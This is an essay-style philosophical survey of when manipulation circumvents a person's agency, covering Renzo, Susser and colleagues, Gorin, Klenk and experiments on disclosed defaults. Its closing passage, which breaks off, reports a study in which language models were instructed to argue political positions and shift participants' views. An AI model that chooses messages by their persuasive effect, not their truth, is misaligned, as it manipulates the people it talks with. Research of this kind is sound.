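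Iago tricks Othello. When Othello goes to Desdemona's bedroom, he believes that she must die, so he is not acting against his judgement. Iago's treatment of Cassio is a better example of pressure. Iago wants Cassio drunk on duty, but Cassio refuses because he has a weak head for drink and has already had one cup. Iago tells him that it is a night of revels and that the others want him to join in. "I'll do't," says Cassio, "but it dislikes me." He gets into a fight and loses his post. Iago has hidden his purpose, but Cassio knows what wine does to him and drinks anyway.

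Noggle argues that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. The encyclopedia entry raises the concern that this leaves something out, since people often experience manipulation as a violation. It also reports Cohen's doubt that mistakes are bad in the right way. The surgeon who sincerely repeats a journal's misprint leads the patient to make the same mistake as she would after a lie. If the mistake accounts for everything bad about the lie, then lying to her is no worse than sincerely repeating the misprint.

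### Renzo's argument that manipulation turns agency against itself

What the misprint lacks is a person who is using the patient's reasoning. Massimo Renzo builds his account on this in *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes at length. With some details from his earlier paper, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person decides how to act, she is trying to do what she has reason to do, and ideally to do it for the right reasons.
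2. A manipulator intentionally interferes with this effort so that she falls short. Either she does not do what she has reason to do, or she does it for the wrong reason.
3. He does not switch off her capacity to respond to reasons. He needs it, because his plan depends on her working out what to do.
4. So he uses that capacity to serve his own ends, and turns it against the purpose for which she exercises it.
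5. The capacity is central to what Kant calls a person's humanity. Manipulation is therefore a special way of using someone merely as a means.

The second step also covers good decisions. Renzo imagines someone who persuades a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy purely on the ground that doing so will impress the boss. The colleague does the right thing, but the influencer has diverted him from the reasons that make it right.

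The third step distinguishes manipulation from a blow to the head, which also stops a person from acting on her reasons. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting Aunt Polly's fence, because Tom has pretended to enjoy it. He has given them what Renzo calls apparent reasons, which do not match their actual reasons.

If this is right, careful reasoning can make a person easier to manipulate. A lie about pain hardly affects a patient who would have signed anything, but a patient who carefully compares the risks relies on the false figure. Othello is careful in this way for a while. He demands proof he can see, and Iago meets the demand by planting Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room. If a maid had left it there by accident, Othello might have drawn the same conclusion, but Renzo says she would not have manipulated him, because she would not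 have meant to mislead him.

Renzo agrees with defenders of the strict view that a lie works only if the target deliberates. They infer that her agency is working properly, whereas he infers that the influencer is using it for his own purposes. Renzo's inference seems better as an account of what the influencer has done. It gives less support to the claim that the target's own thinking is worse than it would be after an honest mistake, but Renzo does not make that claim.

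In the case of Al, Bianca and Clint, he holds Bianca equally responsible whether Al's lie or the lighting misled her, other things being equal. But the lie changes who should bear the harm. If Clint can save his life by killing either Al or Bianca, he should choose Al, because Al owes her protection from the consequences of the mistake he led her into. Al does not owe her protection from the consequences of everything she does. If Bianca uses a grenade when she could have used a gun, knowing that it will injure a bystander, she has to answer for that injury.

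Renzo also denies that Iago's deception removes Othello's responsibility, because Othello would have had no right to kill Desdemona even if she had been unfaithful. Iago made Othello believe in the affair, but Othello chose to kill her for it. This suggests that a deceiver can circumvent a person's agency in one part of a decision but not in the rest.

### Manipulation for the target's own good

Renzo's fourth step is that the manipulator serves his own ends, which seems false when he is trying to help. For example, when Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, the goal is hers, and he may gain nothing from it.

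Renzo replies that Irving is still imposing an end on Tonya, namely that she achieve her goal. Irving treats her happiness as something to bring about, but he doesn't treat her as an agent free to choose whether and how to pursue her goals.

As it stands, this reply also applies to honest persuasion. A friend who talks to Tonya honestly for an hour may want her to stay away just as badly as Irving does, and be just as determined to bring it about. If having that end were enough to impose it, the friend would be imposing it too. The difference must be in the means. The friend leaves Tonya to judge whether the reasons are good, while Irving interferes with her judgement so that she will reach the right answer whatever the reasons are. Renzo can say this, since in his second step he already condemns leading someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. But then that step explains what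 is wrong with benevolent manipulation, and asking whose ends it serves adds little.

Noggle and Hill both think that a good purpose can sometimes outweigh the objection but does not remove it. Noggle discusses a case in which someone manipulates a person into a worse state of mind as a step towards a better one that she could not otherwise reach. He calls all manipulation degrading, but says that whether it is permissible in such a case depends partly on how important the better state is and how bad the intermediate one is.

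### Which reasons count

Saying that someone misuses a person's reasoning implies that it has a proper use, which raises the question of which reasons the patient's deliberation should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that philosophers recognise many kinds of reasons, and argues that accounts like Renzo's are difficult to evaluate until their proponents say which kind they mean.

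If the relevant reasons are the ones the target has given her own beliefs and values, the surgeon's lie seems to do no damage, which brings back Buss's argument. To avoid this, a defender has to count the patient's wish to believe what is true among her own concerns. This is reasonable, since she asked about pain in order to find out about it.

Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, on which manipulation introduces mental states or reasons that are in fact faulty. This standard easily accounts for lies, but applying it requires someone to judge which of other people's reasons are faulty. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). Sarah Skwire objects that they infer manipulation from choices they find irrational, and that this shows contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves.

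Mills judges manipulation by the influencer's own standard, as did Noggle in 1996. Noggle gives two reasons. First, whether a speaker is lying depends on what he believes, and manipulation ought to work the same way. Second, a rule against manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are breaking it. On this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate his listeners, because he thinks they ought to be afraid. Noggle accepts this implication, but adds that what the racist does may be worse than manipulation.

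Noggle's answer is more convincing about manipulation than about circumvention. He defines manipulative action as an attempt. In one of his examples, Satan tempts Christ to turn stones into bread during a fast and fails, so he acts manipulatively without circumventing anyone. Whether an influencer has circumvented someone depends partly on what happened in her deliberation, and the influencer's opinion of his own reasons cannot settle that.

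For ordinary lies, the choice of standard makes little practical difference. The surgeon believes that the claim about pain is false, it is false, and the patient wants the truth. The standards give different results for emotions and values, because people disagree about how frightened, guilty or angry someone ought to be. So the objection only slightly weakens the claim that deception circumvents a person, but it is a more serious problem for attempts to extend that claim to guilt trips and appeals to fear.

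### Nagging and charm

A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody, because the parent knows what he wants and why he keeps asking. People still call this manipulation, as they do charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Those tactics can be just as open, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, it is doubtful that any of them need give the target a faulty mental state.

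A defender of the Mistake Account can reply that the parent thinks the phone is a waste of money and finally buys it against that judgement. Michael Cholbi offers a related explanation, that a worn-down target forms intentions that do not reflect her considered values. He bases this on the theory of "ego depletion", according to which resisting temptation uses up self-control. Large attempts to replicate the laboratory effect have found little sign of it, but one can believe that tired parents give in without accepting the theory.

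But a parent who gives in to nagging isn't always making a mistake. The parent might sensibly decide that peace at home is worth buying a phone. The nagging has then changed the parent's situation, and the parent has responded correctly. Similarly, in an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a patient is not convinced that he should take a drug, but he takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses and he wants to stay on good terms with her. He may be right about the doctor. Cohen doubts Noggle's claim that manipulative pressure works by leading people to choose against their own judgement, and these cases suggest that it often doesn't work this way.

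Charm is even harder to describe as a fault in reasoning. Noggle could say that a charmed person gives the charmer's wishes too much weight, as Gretel does with Hansel's, and this is sometimes true. But wanting to please someone delightful is not obviously an error, and there is no agreed standard for how much his wishes should count.

Defenders of this view would do best to give up the claim that misused reasoning explains all manipulation. The patient who takes the drug to please his doctor knows what she is doing and why it is working on him. If he has a complaint, it is about how hard she made it to refuse, which is closer to a complaint about coercion. The lender and the surgeon's patient have a different complaint, that their reasoning was misused, and the nagging case does not weaken it. Gorin's cases of people who manipulate with sound arguments require the same concession, because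 a target who reasons well from true premises has made no mistake that the influencer could have induced.

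## The view that hidden influence is what circumvents a person

Some philosophers think an influence circumvents a person when she can't see it, but leaves the decision hers when she can, however unpleasant or unreasonable the influence may be. On this view, the surgeon's patient is circumvented because she has no idea that anyone has misled her about pain. A parent who gives in to nagging is not, because the parent knows what the teenager is doing.

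The best-known version of this view is in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019). They define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware of" if she tried to work out what was affecting her decision. They had targeted advertising and phone apps in mind, but the definition applies to any influencer. In a longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), they add that a manipulator takes his target's place as the one who decides, so their account is also an account of circumvention.

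### Why it would matter that an influence is hidden

Susser and colleagues imagine the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that late hours would bring in more commission because people shop later in summer, offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who refuses. The threat may leave the staff with only one acceptable option, but they understand their situation and can explain afterwards why they stayed. If she actually has no authority to sack anyone, the staff will give the same explanation, but it will be wrong, since they know that she is influencing them but are mistaken about how.

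Nobody makes decisions free of all influence. On this view, people are still part-authors of what they do, because they can usually notice the influences on them and take them into account. Once a woman knows someone wants her to sign a form, she can ask what he stands to gain, discount what he says, put off the decision or happily go along with him. She can't respond in any of these ways to an influence she doesn't know about. Susser and colleagues conclude that hidden influence damages both parts of autonomy, because it makes her deliberate less competently and leads her to a decision she cannot endorse as her own.

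Susser and colleagues' test for manipulation is awareness, not rationality, and they illustrate it with two cases about a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, her friends parade the finest martinis in front of her until she has one. In the second, different friends, who know she worries about her weight, secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She reads the articles and stays sober, which she herself thinks is the better choice. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated her. Noggle's theory of ideals suggests the opposite, since the first group gave her a desire she had good reason not to act on, and the second gave her relevant information.

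This view implies that the articles circumvented her agency, which is hard to accept. She could judge them as she would any others, and she was unaware only of why they had appeared that day. If that is enough to take a decision away from someone, then so is leaving a holiday brochure on the kitchen table without admitting that one wants to go to Greece. She might well feel played if she found out about the plan, but that wouldn't mean she had lost control of her decision.

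### How the view sorts the surgeon's options

If the surgeon argues openly, the patient hears the reasons, knows that the surgeon favours operating and can allow for that. The lie is like the manager's empty threat in that the patient knows the surgeon is influencing her but not that one of the facts is made up. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of hidden influence.

The omission is hidden too, but how well depends on the circumstances. If the consent form in the patient's hand lists lasting pain on its second page, she could find out about it in a minute. It is odd that this should make the omission much less of a circumvention, because she could discover the lie just as quickly from the same page, and nobody would call the lie open for that reason.

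The patient who is told "90 survive" could work out how many die. But she probably doesn't know that the wording affects her, or that the surgeon chose it because it would. Susser and colleagues include framing among the manipulator's methods. They also discuss how Minnesota tried to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did. The statement was true, but they consider it plausibly manipulative because its purpose may have been hidden.

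Cass Sunstein objects that it is too hard to say how much an influencer must reveal. If a government puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets, does it also have to explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues reply that reliable assumptions are enough. A smoker can guess why the warnings are there and roughly how they work. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, her guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

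This reply explains the omission better than the original definition does. Patients assume that surgeons mention serious risks, and the surgeon exploits that assumption whether or not the risk appears on page two. It also makes the wording a less clear case, because few patients assume anything about whether they will hear a survival rate or a death rate.

### Hiding the influence and hiding the intention

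In the cases of the articles and the bribed officials, the target can see what is influencing her but not its purpose. Theorists disagree about whether the influence or its purpose has to be hidden.

The political theorist Alan Ware wrote in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how the manipulator is affecting her choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Strudler thinks it is sufficient for manipulation, though not necessary, that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Strudler's condition is narrower than Ware's, because some influences that people overlook would work just as well if they noticed them.

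Radim Belohrad argues that manipulation requires a hidden intention. He holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. Gregory Whitfield requires that the manipulator use methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions towards the target.

Suppose the surgeon describes every risk, including pain, and argues soundly for the operation, but secretly wants to do it for the fee. The patient understands how the surgeon is influencing her, so this isn't manipulation on Ware's account, though it seems to be on Belohrad's. The encyclopedia entry suggests that a hidden intention might matter because a target who doesn't know the influencer's real aim is less likely to think hard about whether to resist. But this patient would have found nothing wrong even if she had thought harder. A hidden motive seems to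 threaten her agency only when it stops her from discovering something that bears on her decision.

Susser and colleagues add that the influencer must intend the influence to be hidden. This fits the way people talk about manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, cite Marcia Baron's strange example of someone who apologises for manipulating a friend but insists that he didn't mean to or even realise he was doing it. Kate Manne, however, argues that people can manipulate others unwittingly.

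In an account of circumvention, though, requiring the influence to be intentional conflicts with the reason for caring whether it is hidden. If hidden influence is a problem because a person can't weigh an influence she doesn't notice, an accidental one should be just as bad. Susser and colleagues reply that people expect some causes of their experience to escape their notice, but don't expect others to meddle with their decisions on purpose. That explains why they would feel betrayed, but not why an intentional influence would leave them with less control over a decision than an accidental one.

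### Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure

The usual counterexamples to this view are nagging and open peer pressure, which also posed problems for Noggle's Mistake Account, and guilt trips whose target knows what the other person is after. Susser and colleagues suspect that open guilt trips and temptations are usually failed attempts at hidden ones, so that, strictly speaking, the person has tried to manipulate someone and failed. This may be true of some guilt trips, but it is hardly true of nagging, which works only if its target notices it.

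The other reply is a dilemma. If the target can't resist the pressure, the influencer has coerced her, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has merely acted on bad reasons. They apply this to an example of Gorin's, in which an employee openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to drink so that he is promoted instead of her. They take a similar view of Uber lining up a driver's next ride before the current one ends. Drivers may feel pressured, but they can see what the company is doing, so this is not obviously manipulation.

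The problem is in the first half of the dilemma. Susser and colleagues say that coercion removes a person's acceptable options but leaves her ability to decide intact. An alcoholic who can't resist a drink still has an acceptable option, which is to refuse it, but she is unable to take that option. In a clearer case, the surgeon holds up a syringe, tells the patient that it contains something that will make her say yes, and injects her. The surgeon has not threatened her or given her anything to weigh, and she doesn't decide anything. She knows what is happening, yet the injection circumvents her as thoroughly as the drug in the water did.

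Whitfield's account does better with guilt trips. A grandmother who says "Don't worry about me, I'm used to eating alone" can always deny trying to make anyone feel guilty. But a teenager who has asked for the same phone every evening for a month can't plausibly deny wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and peer pressure don't obviously require deniable intentions, either to work or to count as manipulation.

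As with the strict view, these tactics count more against the definition of manipulation than against the account of circumvention. The syringe is the more serious counterexample, because it shows that a person can be fully aware of an influence and still not decide for herself. Michael Klenk drops the requirement that influence be hidden and instead considers whether the influencer cares about good reasons.

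### Experiments that warn people about a default

Most real influences are much weaker than the syringe, and awareness may be enough to restore a person's control over them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, objects that they treat manipulation and loss of autonomy as the same thing, although someone can manipulate a person without taking away her autonomy. On this view, we need experiments to find out whether a manipulative technology reduces anyone's autonomy.

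Most of the relevant experiments concern defaults. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box already ticked on a form. Defaults are a standard example of a nudge, which steers people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding any option or changing the incentives much. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that nudges of this kind "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling people about a default should weaken its effect.

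Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, tested this with hypothetical advance directives. An advance directive records what treatment a person would want if she were too ill to say. The participants were unpaid volunteers, either Carnegie Mellon University alumni or *New York Times* readers, with an average age of about 50. The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another. Each completed a form about five treatments, including dialysis, feeding tubes and ventilators. They were randomly assigned forms with answers already ticked either for comfort, which meant declining the treatments, or for prolonging life.

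Before completing the form, half the participants read a warning that explained what defaults are, that one group's forms favoured comfort and the other's favoured longer life, and how to change an answer. The rest read the same information afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with no answers ticked in advance. The table shows how often participants chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

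| When participants learned about the default | Chose comfort, comfort default | Chose comfort, prolong default | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After this choice | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Before this choice | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| After a first choice, now choosing again with no default | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The warning seems to have removed about two fifths of the effect. The remaining effect was statistically significant for the five treatments combined, but among the individual treatments it was significant only for dialysis. Perhaps the most striking result is in the last row, where people had learned that a random procedure had ticked their boxes and had a blank form to fill in, yet many of their answers still followed the original default.

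The figures also suggest that warning participants about the default may have helped them apply their own values. On the first form, about 80% said their overall goal was comfort rather than a longer life, whichever default they had. Those who read the warning before choosing treatments chose comfort more often under either default, and left fewer treatment decisions to someone else.

But the warning described an experiment in which other people had received the opposite default. It did not reveal an influencer with a goal, so there was nobody whose motives the participants might distrust. A hospital that admitted ticking "comfort" because it wanted patients to choose comfort would reveal such a goal. Loewenstein and colleagues conjecture that this admission would make the default more persistent, because patients would take it as advice. Some patients might instead suspect the hospital of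 trying to save money.

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018), in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, tested a default in a laboratory with real money. The default was to contribute €8 of a €10 fee towards cutting carbon emissions. Some participants also learned that the default might influence them, some learned its purpose, and some learned both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect, although a working-paper version describes the findings on the first disclosure as "somewhat inconclusive". A later meta-analysis lists 333, 210 and 212 participants for the study's three comparisons.

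That meta-analysis, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), combines 117 results from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. It does not include the experiment on advance directives. On average, people followed a nudge slightly more often when they had been warned about it. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). Two corrections for publication bias reduced the difference to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when Bruns and colleagues included only studies with a no-nudge comparison group. Disclosure therefore probably makes little difference on average to the nudges that researchers have studied, 88% of which were defaults.

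In some experiments, though, disclosing a default weakened its effect. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reports that in one experiment by Gråd and colleagues, disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another, by Steffel and colleagues, people choosing features for an imaginary apartment took fewer luxury extras when they knew about the default, but just as many environmentally friendly ones. Michaelsen suspects that people's reactions to disclosure depend largely on whether they like the choice the nudge encourages.

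### What a lasting effect shows

Michaelsen also explains why these results are weaker evidence about awareness than they seem. People who are told about a nudge don't always take it in. In several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. Many people also notice defaults that nobody has pointed out, including 71% of the students in one experiment. In two others, about a third of participants noticed a ticked box without help, and just under 60% did when a message mentioned it. The "aware" and "unaware" groups may therefore behave alike because they differ so little in what they know. But the few studies that checked awareness suggest that people who understand the nudge behave much like everyone else.

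Another problem is that the researcher is usually the one who benefits. In a common task, researchers ask participants to answer extra questions for no extra pay. One disclosure told participants that by agreeing they would guarantee that "we will be able to accomplish our research objectives", which is as much a request as a warning. People who depend on researchers to approve their pay may well comply, and their compliance is weak evidence of how they would respond to a disclosed default from a bank.

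Even with these problems fixed, a lasting effect could have several explanations. A person might understand a default and accept it because she has no strong preference or because she takes it as sensible advice. In either case, her agency is working normally. Or she might be trying to set the default aside and failing, just as someone who has measured two lines and found them equal can still see one as longer. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from group averages. They would have to find people who want to resist a default and test whether they can.

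The results count against the idea that defaults work only because people are unaware of them, so disclosed defaults do not fit Strudler's description. But they don't show that defaults are irresistible. In Loewenstein and colleagues' experiment, most people whose default was to prolong life did not choose that option, whether or not they had read the warning first.

Being able to see an influence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to resist it. Mele's Carl usually resists the urge to snack, although he knows nothing of the subliminal message behind it. The patient facing the syringe knows all about the influence but can't resist it at all.

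Transparency does give a person the chance to correct for an influence. Carl can refuse the snack, but he can't look away from the screen to avoid the message. A patient who doesn't know that her surgeon has left out a risk may still refuse the operation, perhaps because she is afraid of hospitals, but she can't ask about that risk. The lie would stop working if the surgeon admitted that the claim about pain was false, and there would be no omission if the surgeon told her about the pain, so both methods depend on her ignorance. The drug works without it, so hiddenness can't be what makes the drug a circumvention, though it may explain how the lie and the omission circumvent her.

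## The view that what matters is whether the influencer cares about good reasons

Suppose the surgeon tells the patient everything, including the pain, and argues soundly that she should have the operation. The surgeon does this only because it is the most likely way to get her signature, and would have lied without hesitation if a lie had seemed more likely to work. The patient reasons well from true premises and knows what the surgeon wants her to do. Moti Gorin and Michael Klenk think the surgeon still manipulates her, because the surgeon doesn't care whether the reasons are good.

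### Gorin's case against "bypass or subvert"

Gorin tries to refute the claim, which goes back to Stern, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. He considers each possible meaning of the claim and looks for a case of manipulation that doesn't fit it.

The Election case concerns whether manipulation must bypass a person's reasoning. Jones, a presidential candidate, needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some of them vote for him because they think he is like them. Jones has not bypassed their reasoning, since he is counting on them to draw a conclusion from the quotations. Gorin's earlier working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, adds a researcher recruiting terminally ill patients for a drug trial. The researcher admits that the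 new drug often has serious side effects, but says that it extends life for twice as long as the standard one. He doesn't mention that this means two months rather than one. His plan also depends on the patients weighing what he tells them.

Defenders of the formula can reply that Jones and the researcher subvert the reasoning they engage. Some manipulators, like the officials who frighten the public, do actively interfere with the target's reasoning. In another example, which Gorin borrows from Cave, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play triggers his companion's compulsion to go home and check the stove.

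Futile Treatment involves no such interference. Ms Jackson is ninety and probably has no more than six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening, but Dr Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, because other patients would benefit more. To avoid hurting her, he tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, rather than that 90% do. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. He exploits a bias she already had, without frightening or confusing her. Part of what seems wrong here may be a simpler deception, though, since she thinks she is making a choice that he has already made.

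If subverting a person's capacities means preventing those capacities from serving her ends, the formula covers Ms Jackson, who wants any treatment that might help her. But a doctor could use the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the choice that the patient's considered judgment supports. The framing would then serve the patient's ends, which is the function of the patient's capacities.

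Gorin's main counterexample is Lucrative Suicide. Jacques believes in God, and believes that without God his life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence that he can find. Jacques thinks them over calmly, accepts them and kills himself, as his own values require.

In Gorin's story, James presents only one side, so Jacques may be reasoning from a biased selection of arguments. If James had included the best replies and Jacques had still found them unconvincing, it would be harder to say that James had manipulated him, although James would be just as wicked for wanting Jacques dead.

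If subverting a person's reasoning means steering her away from what the reasons really support, then James does subvert Jacques's reasoning. God's non-existence is arguably a bad reason to die, and James exploits Jacques's belief that it is a good one. Gorin replies that manipulators care about what works, and good reasons often work. He thinks Mills and Noggle, who tie manipulation to what the manipulator himself considers faulty, both miss this.

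Gorin gives two cases in which the manipulator uses only good reasons. In Trust Me, a speaker plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months' time. So that she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. In Global Warming, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, but can't win on that issue. She finds out from polling experts which other policies are popular, argues well for them, wins, and starts cutting emissions against the wishes of most of her voters. Gorin allows us to suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. He concludes that a person can be manipulated into doing what she has good reason to do, and can do it for those very reasons.

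### Sound arguments with a hidden purpose

The listener in Trust Me accepts the conclusions of the speaker's arguments and comes to trust him. If she later read his diary, she would have no reason to give up the conclusions, because the arguments support them whatever his motive was. But she would stop trusting him, because she had assumed that he gave her good advice for its own sake. So he seems to have used sound arguments to manipulate her into trusting him, but not into believing their conclusions.

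Gorin says that the listener never had a reason to distrust the speaker, since he never told the lie. But his intention to lie to her was a reason for distrust, even though he left before he could act on it. Someone who thinks that deception circumvents a person by misusing her reasoning can say that the speaker misused the listener's reasoning about him.

A similar reply applies to Global Warming. A voter chooses a president, not separate policies, and what Green most wants to do in office bears directly on that choice. Even if her arguments for the popular policies are good, she avoids drawing attention to her main purpose. This makes her more like the surgeon who doesn't mention the pain than like an honest persuader.

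Gorin partly accepts this diagnosis in his draft, where he says that the speaker in Trust Me masks his intentions. He also describes Carlos, who has just had a poor performance review and tells his boss, Lucinda, that her reorganisation of the company was brilliant. Carlos thinks so, but he would have said it even if he didn't. Lucinda is wrong only about why he is praising her work. Gorin proposes a "Transparency Norm", under which people should not hide their intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to her plans or interests.

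Gorin denies that all manipulation involves deception, citing the employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink. But that employee gives his colleague no good reason to drink. Gorin has cases in which the influencer's aims are open and cases in which the reasons are good, but none that clearly combines the two. A barrister in court comes close. Jurors know that he would argue for whichever side had hired him and that he picks the arguments most likely to win. If the arguments are sound, it would be odd to say that he manipulates the jurors, and even odder to say that he circumvents their agency.

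### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin's own theory in the draft is that manipulation is influence that fails to track reasons. Someone honestly trying to persuade a friend will normally stop if she notices that her argument is unsound, even if the friend is going along with it, whereas a manipulator will carry on as long as the argument works. If the manipulator's target ends up doing what she has good reason to do, Gorin considers this luck.

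The theory also has to cover people who manipulate others for the others' own good. In Gorin's example, Mildred has dementia and an infection, and her son Nathaniel can't persuade her to go to hospital. She sometimes mistakes him for her late husband, so he waits until she does and then, posing as her husband, tells her to go. Nathaniel wants her to go because she has good reason to, and would drop the plan if he learned that the hospital could not help. But he chose his method only because it would work, and the pretence has nothing to do with why she should go. Gorin suggests that such influence is wrong unless the target is unable to respond to the relevant reasons, as Mildred may be. Even then, he thinks, nobody may lead her into something bad for her.

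It is hard to show on this theory that a surgeon who tells the truth, but would have lied if necessary, circumvents the patient's agency. The patient is in much the same position as Frankfurt's Jones, whom Black was ready to control but never needed to. The surgeon's willingness to lie reflects badly on the surgeon, but it doesn't affect what the patient hears or how she thinks about it.

Gorin's remark about luck suggests a reply. The patient can check whether an argument is logical, but she has to take the surgeon's word that 30 people in 100 have lasting pain. If the surgeon would have given her whatever figure would persuade her, she heard the true one by luck, as someone might read the right time from a stopped clock. Her belief is true, but she is not as well informed as she thinks. This is probably the best reason to believe that an influencer's indifference affects the target's agency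 as well as the influencer's character, but it applies only to the extent that the target relies on the influencer's word.

Gorin does not claim that manipulation always takes a decision away from the target. He says that Jacques kills himself autonomously, and he argues that, on the most plausible theories of autonomy, a manipulated choice can still be autonomous.

### Klenk on careless influence

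Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, reaches a similar view by objecting to Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation has to stay hidden. On their view, a customer who sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride thereby prevents the manipulation. Klenk thinks this makes manipulation depend too much on how alert the target is. Their view also suggests that people who fail to notice manipulation are partly at fault, and that governments should educate the public rather than restrain manipulators.

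Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method while disregarding whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for it. An influencer can therefore manipulate someone even if he cares whether she has such reasons. For example, a school cafeteria manager puts the salad first because it is good for the pupils, but he would do so whether or not it helped them see why they should eat it, so his influence is careless. Parents often influence small children in the same way, and Klenk suspects that careless influence is often permissible.

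In the working paper *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk tests whether an influencer cares about good reasons by asking whether she would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed reasons to the target. One of his examples is a politician who does not care about the environment but gives voters good arguments for protecting it, because that is what they want to hear. She would not have changed her method, so by this test she manipulates them. Klenk compares manipulation to what Frankfurt called bullshit, speech made without regard for its truth.

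In the same paper, Klenk rejects the test of whether the influencer cares about the target doing what is reasonable for her. He says a marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine is not manipulating anyone, even if he doesn't care what is good for the people who see it. That seems right, but Klenk's own test may count the marketer as manipulative too. The marketer probably chose the poster because it would sell the medicine, and he might have used a catchy tune if he had expected it to sell more.

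Klenk's account does better than its rivals with nagging, emotional blackmail and peer pressure. The teenager who nags for a phone doesn't care whether his nagging helps his parents see a reason for buying one. However, the account also covers the smile at the clerk and probably the cologne on a date. Klenk can accept this, since he doesn't use "manipulative" as a criticism. But if we used his account to define circumvention, the smile would be in the same class as the drug in the water, although the drug takes the decision away from the patient completely and the smile hardly affects the clerk's. Klenk sees no conceptual connection between manipulation and loss of autonomy, but he thinks manipulation often leads to that loss, because a careless influencer gives the target less opportunity to understand her situation.

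### Manipulating without meaning to

Marcia Baron and Kate Manne both relax the requirement that a manipulator have a plan. According to Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of steering other people too much, in the wrong ways or towards the wrong ends. The opposite vice, which Baron calls isolationism, is influencing others too little. In "The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation" (2014), Baron argues that a manipulator must intend to get the other person to do something and be reckless about how he goes about it, but need not think of what he is doing as manipulation.

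Manne's example, also from 2014, is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. She seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend this and might sincerely deny it.

Joan seems to have a purpose, though she is unaware of it. If her presents were simply generous and a neglectful nephew happened to feel guilty, few people would say that she had manipulated him. Klenk's definition can include her, because it requires an aim but not a conscious one. None of these accounts clearly applies to an influencer with no aim.

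### Honest persuasion that crowds out thinking

George Tsai's "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014) raises the opposite difficulty, that a persuader can care a great deal about good reasons and still treat someone disrespectfully. Tsai argues that offering someone reasons can be disrespectful when it comes from distrust of her ability to find or weigh them, conveys that distrust to her, and deprives her of the chance to consider them herself.

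Suppose the patient asks for a weekend to think, and on Saturday morning the surgeon rings her with a fair summary of everything she was about to look up. Every claim is true, and the surgeon would withdraw any argument that turned out to be bad. Gorin and Klenk would have no objection, yet the patient might reasonably be annoyed. She can still judge what she has heard, so the surgeon has not misled her or taken the decision away, but she has lost the chance to reach the answer on her own. How much this matters depends on the patient, and a frightened one might be grateful for the call. But Tsai is right that respecting someone's deliberation can require leaving her time and room for it, and an influencer who cares about good reasons may still not do that.

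### Systems that choose messages by their effect

Gorin's manipulator judges arguments only by whether they work. Researchers can now build systems that evaluate arguments this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

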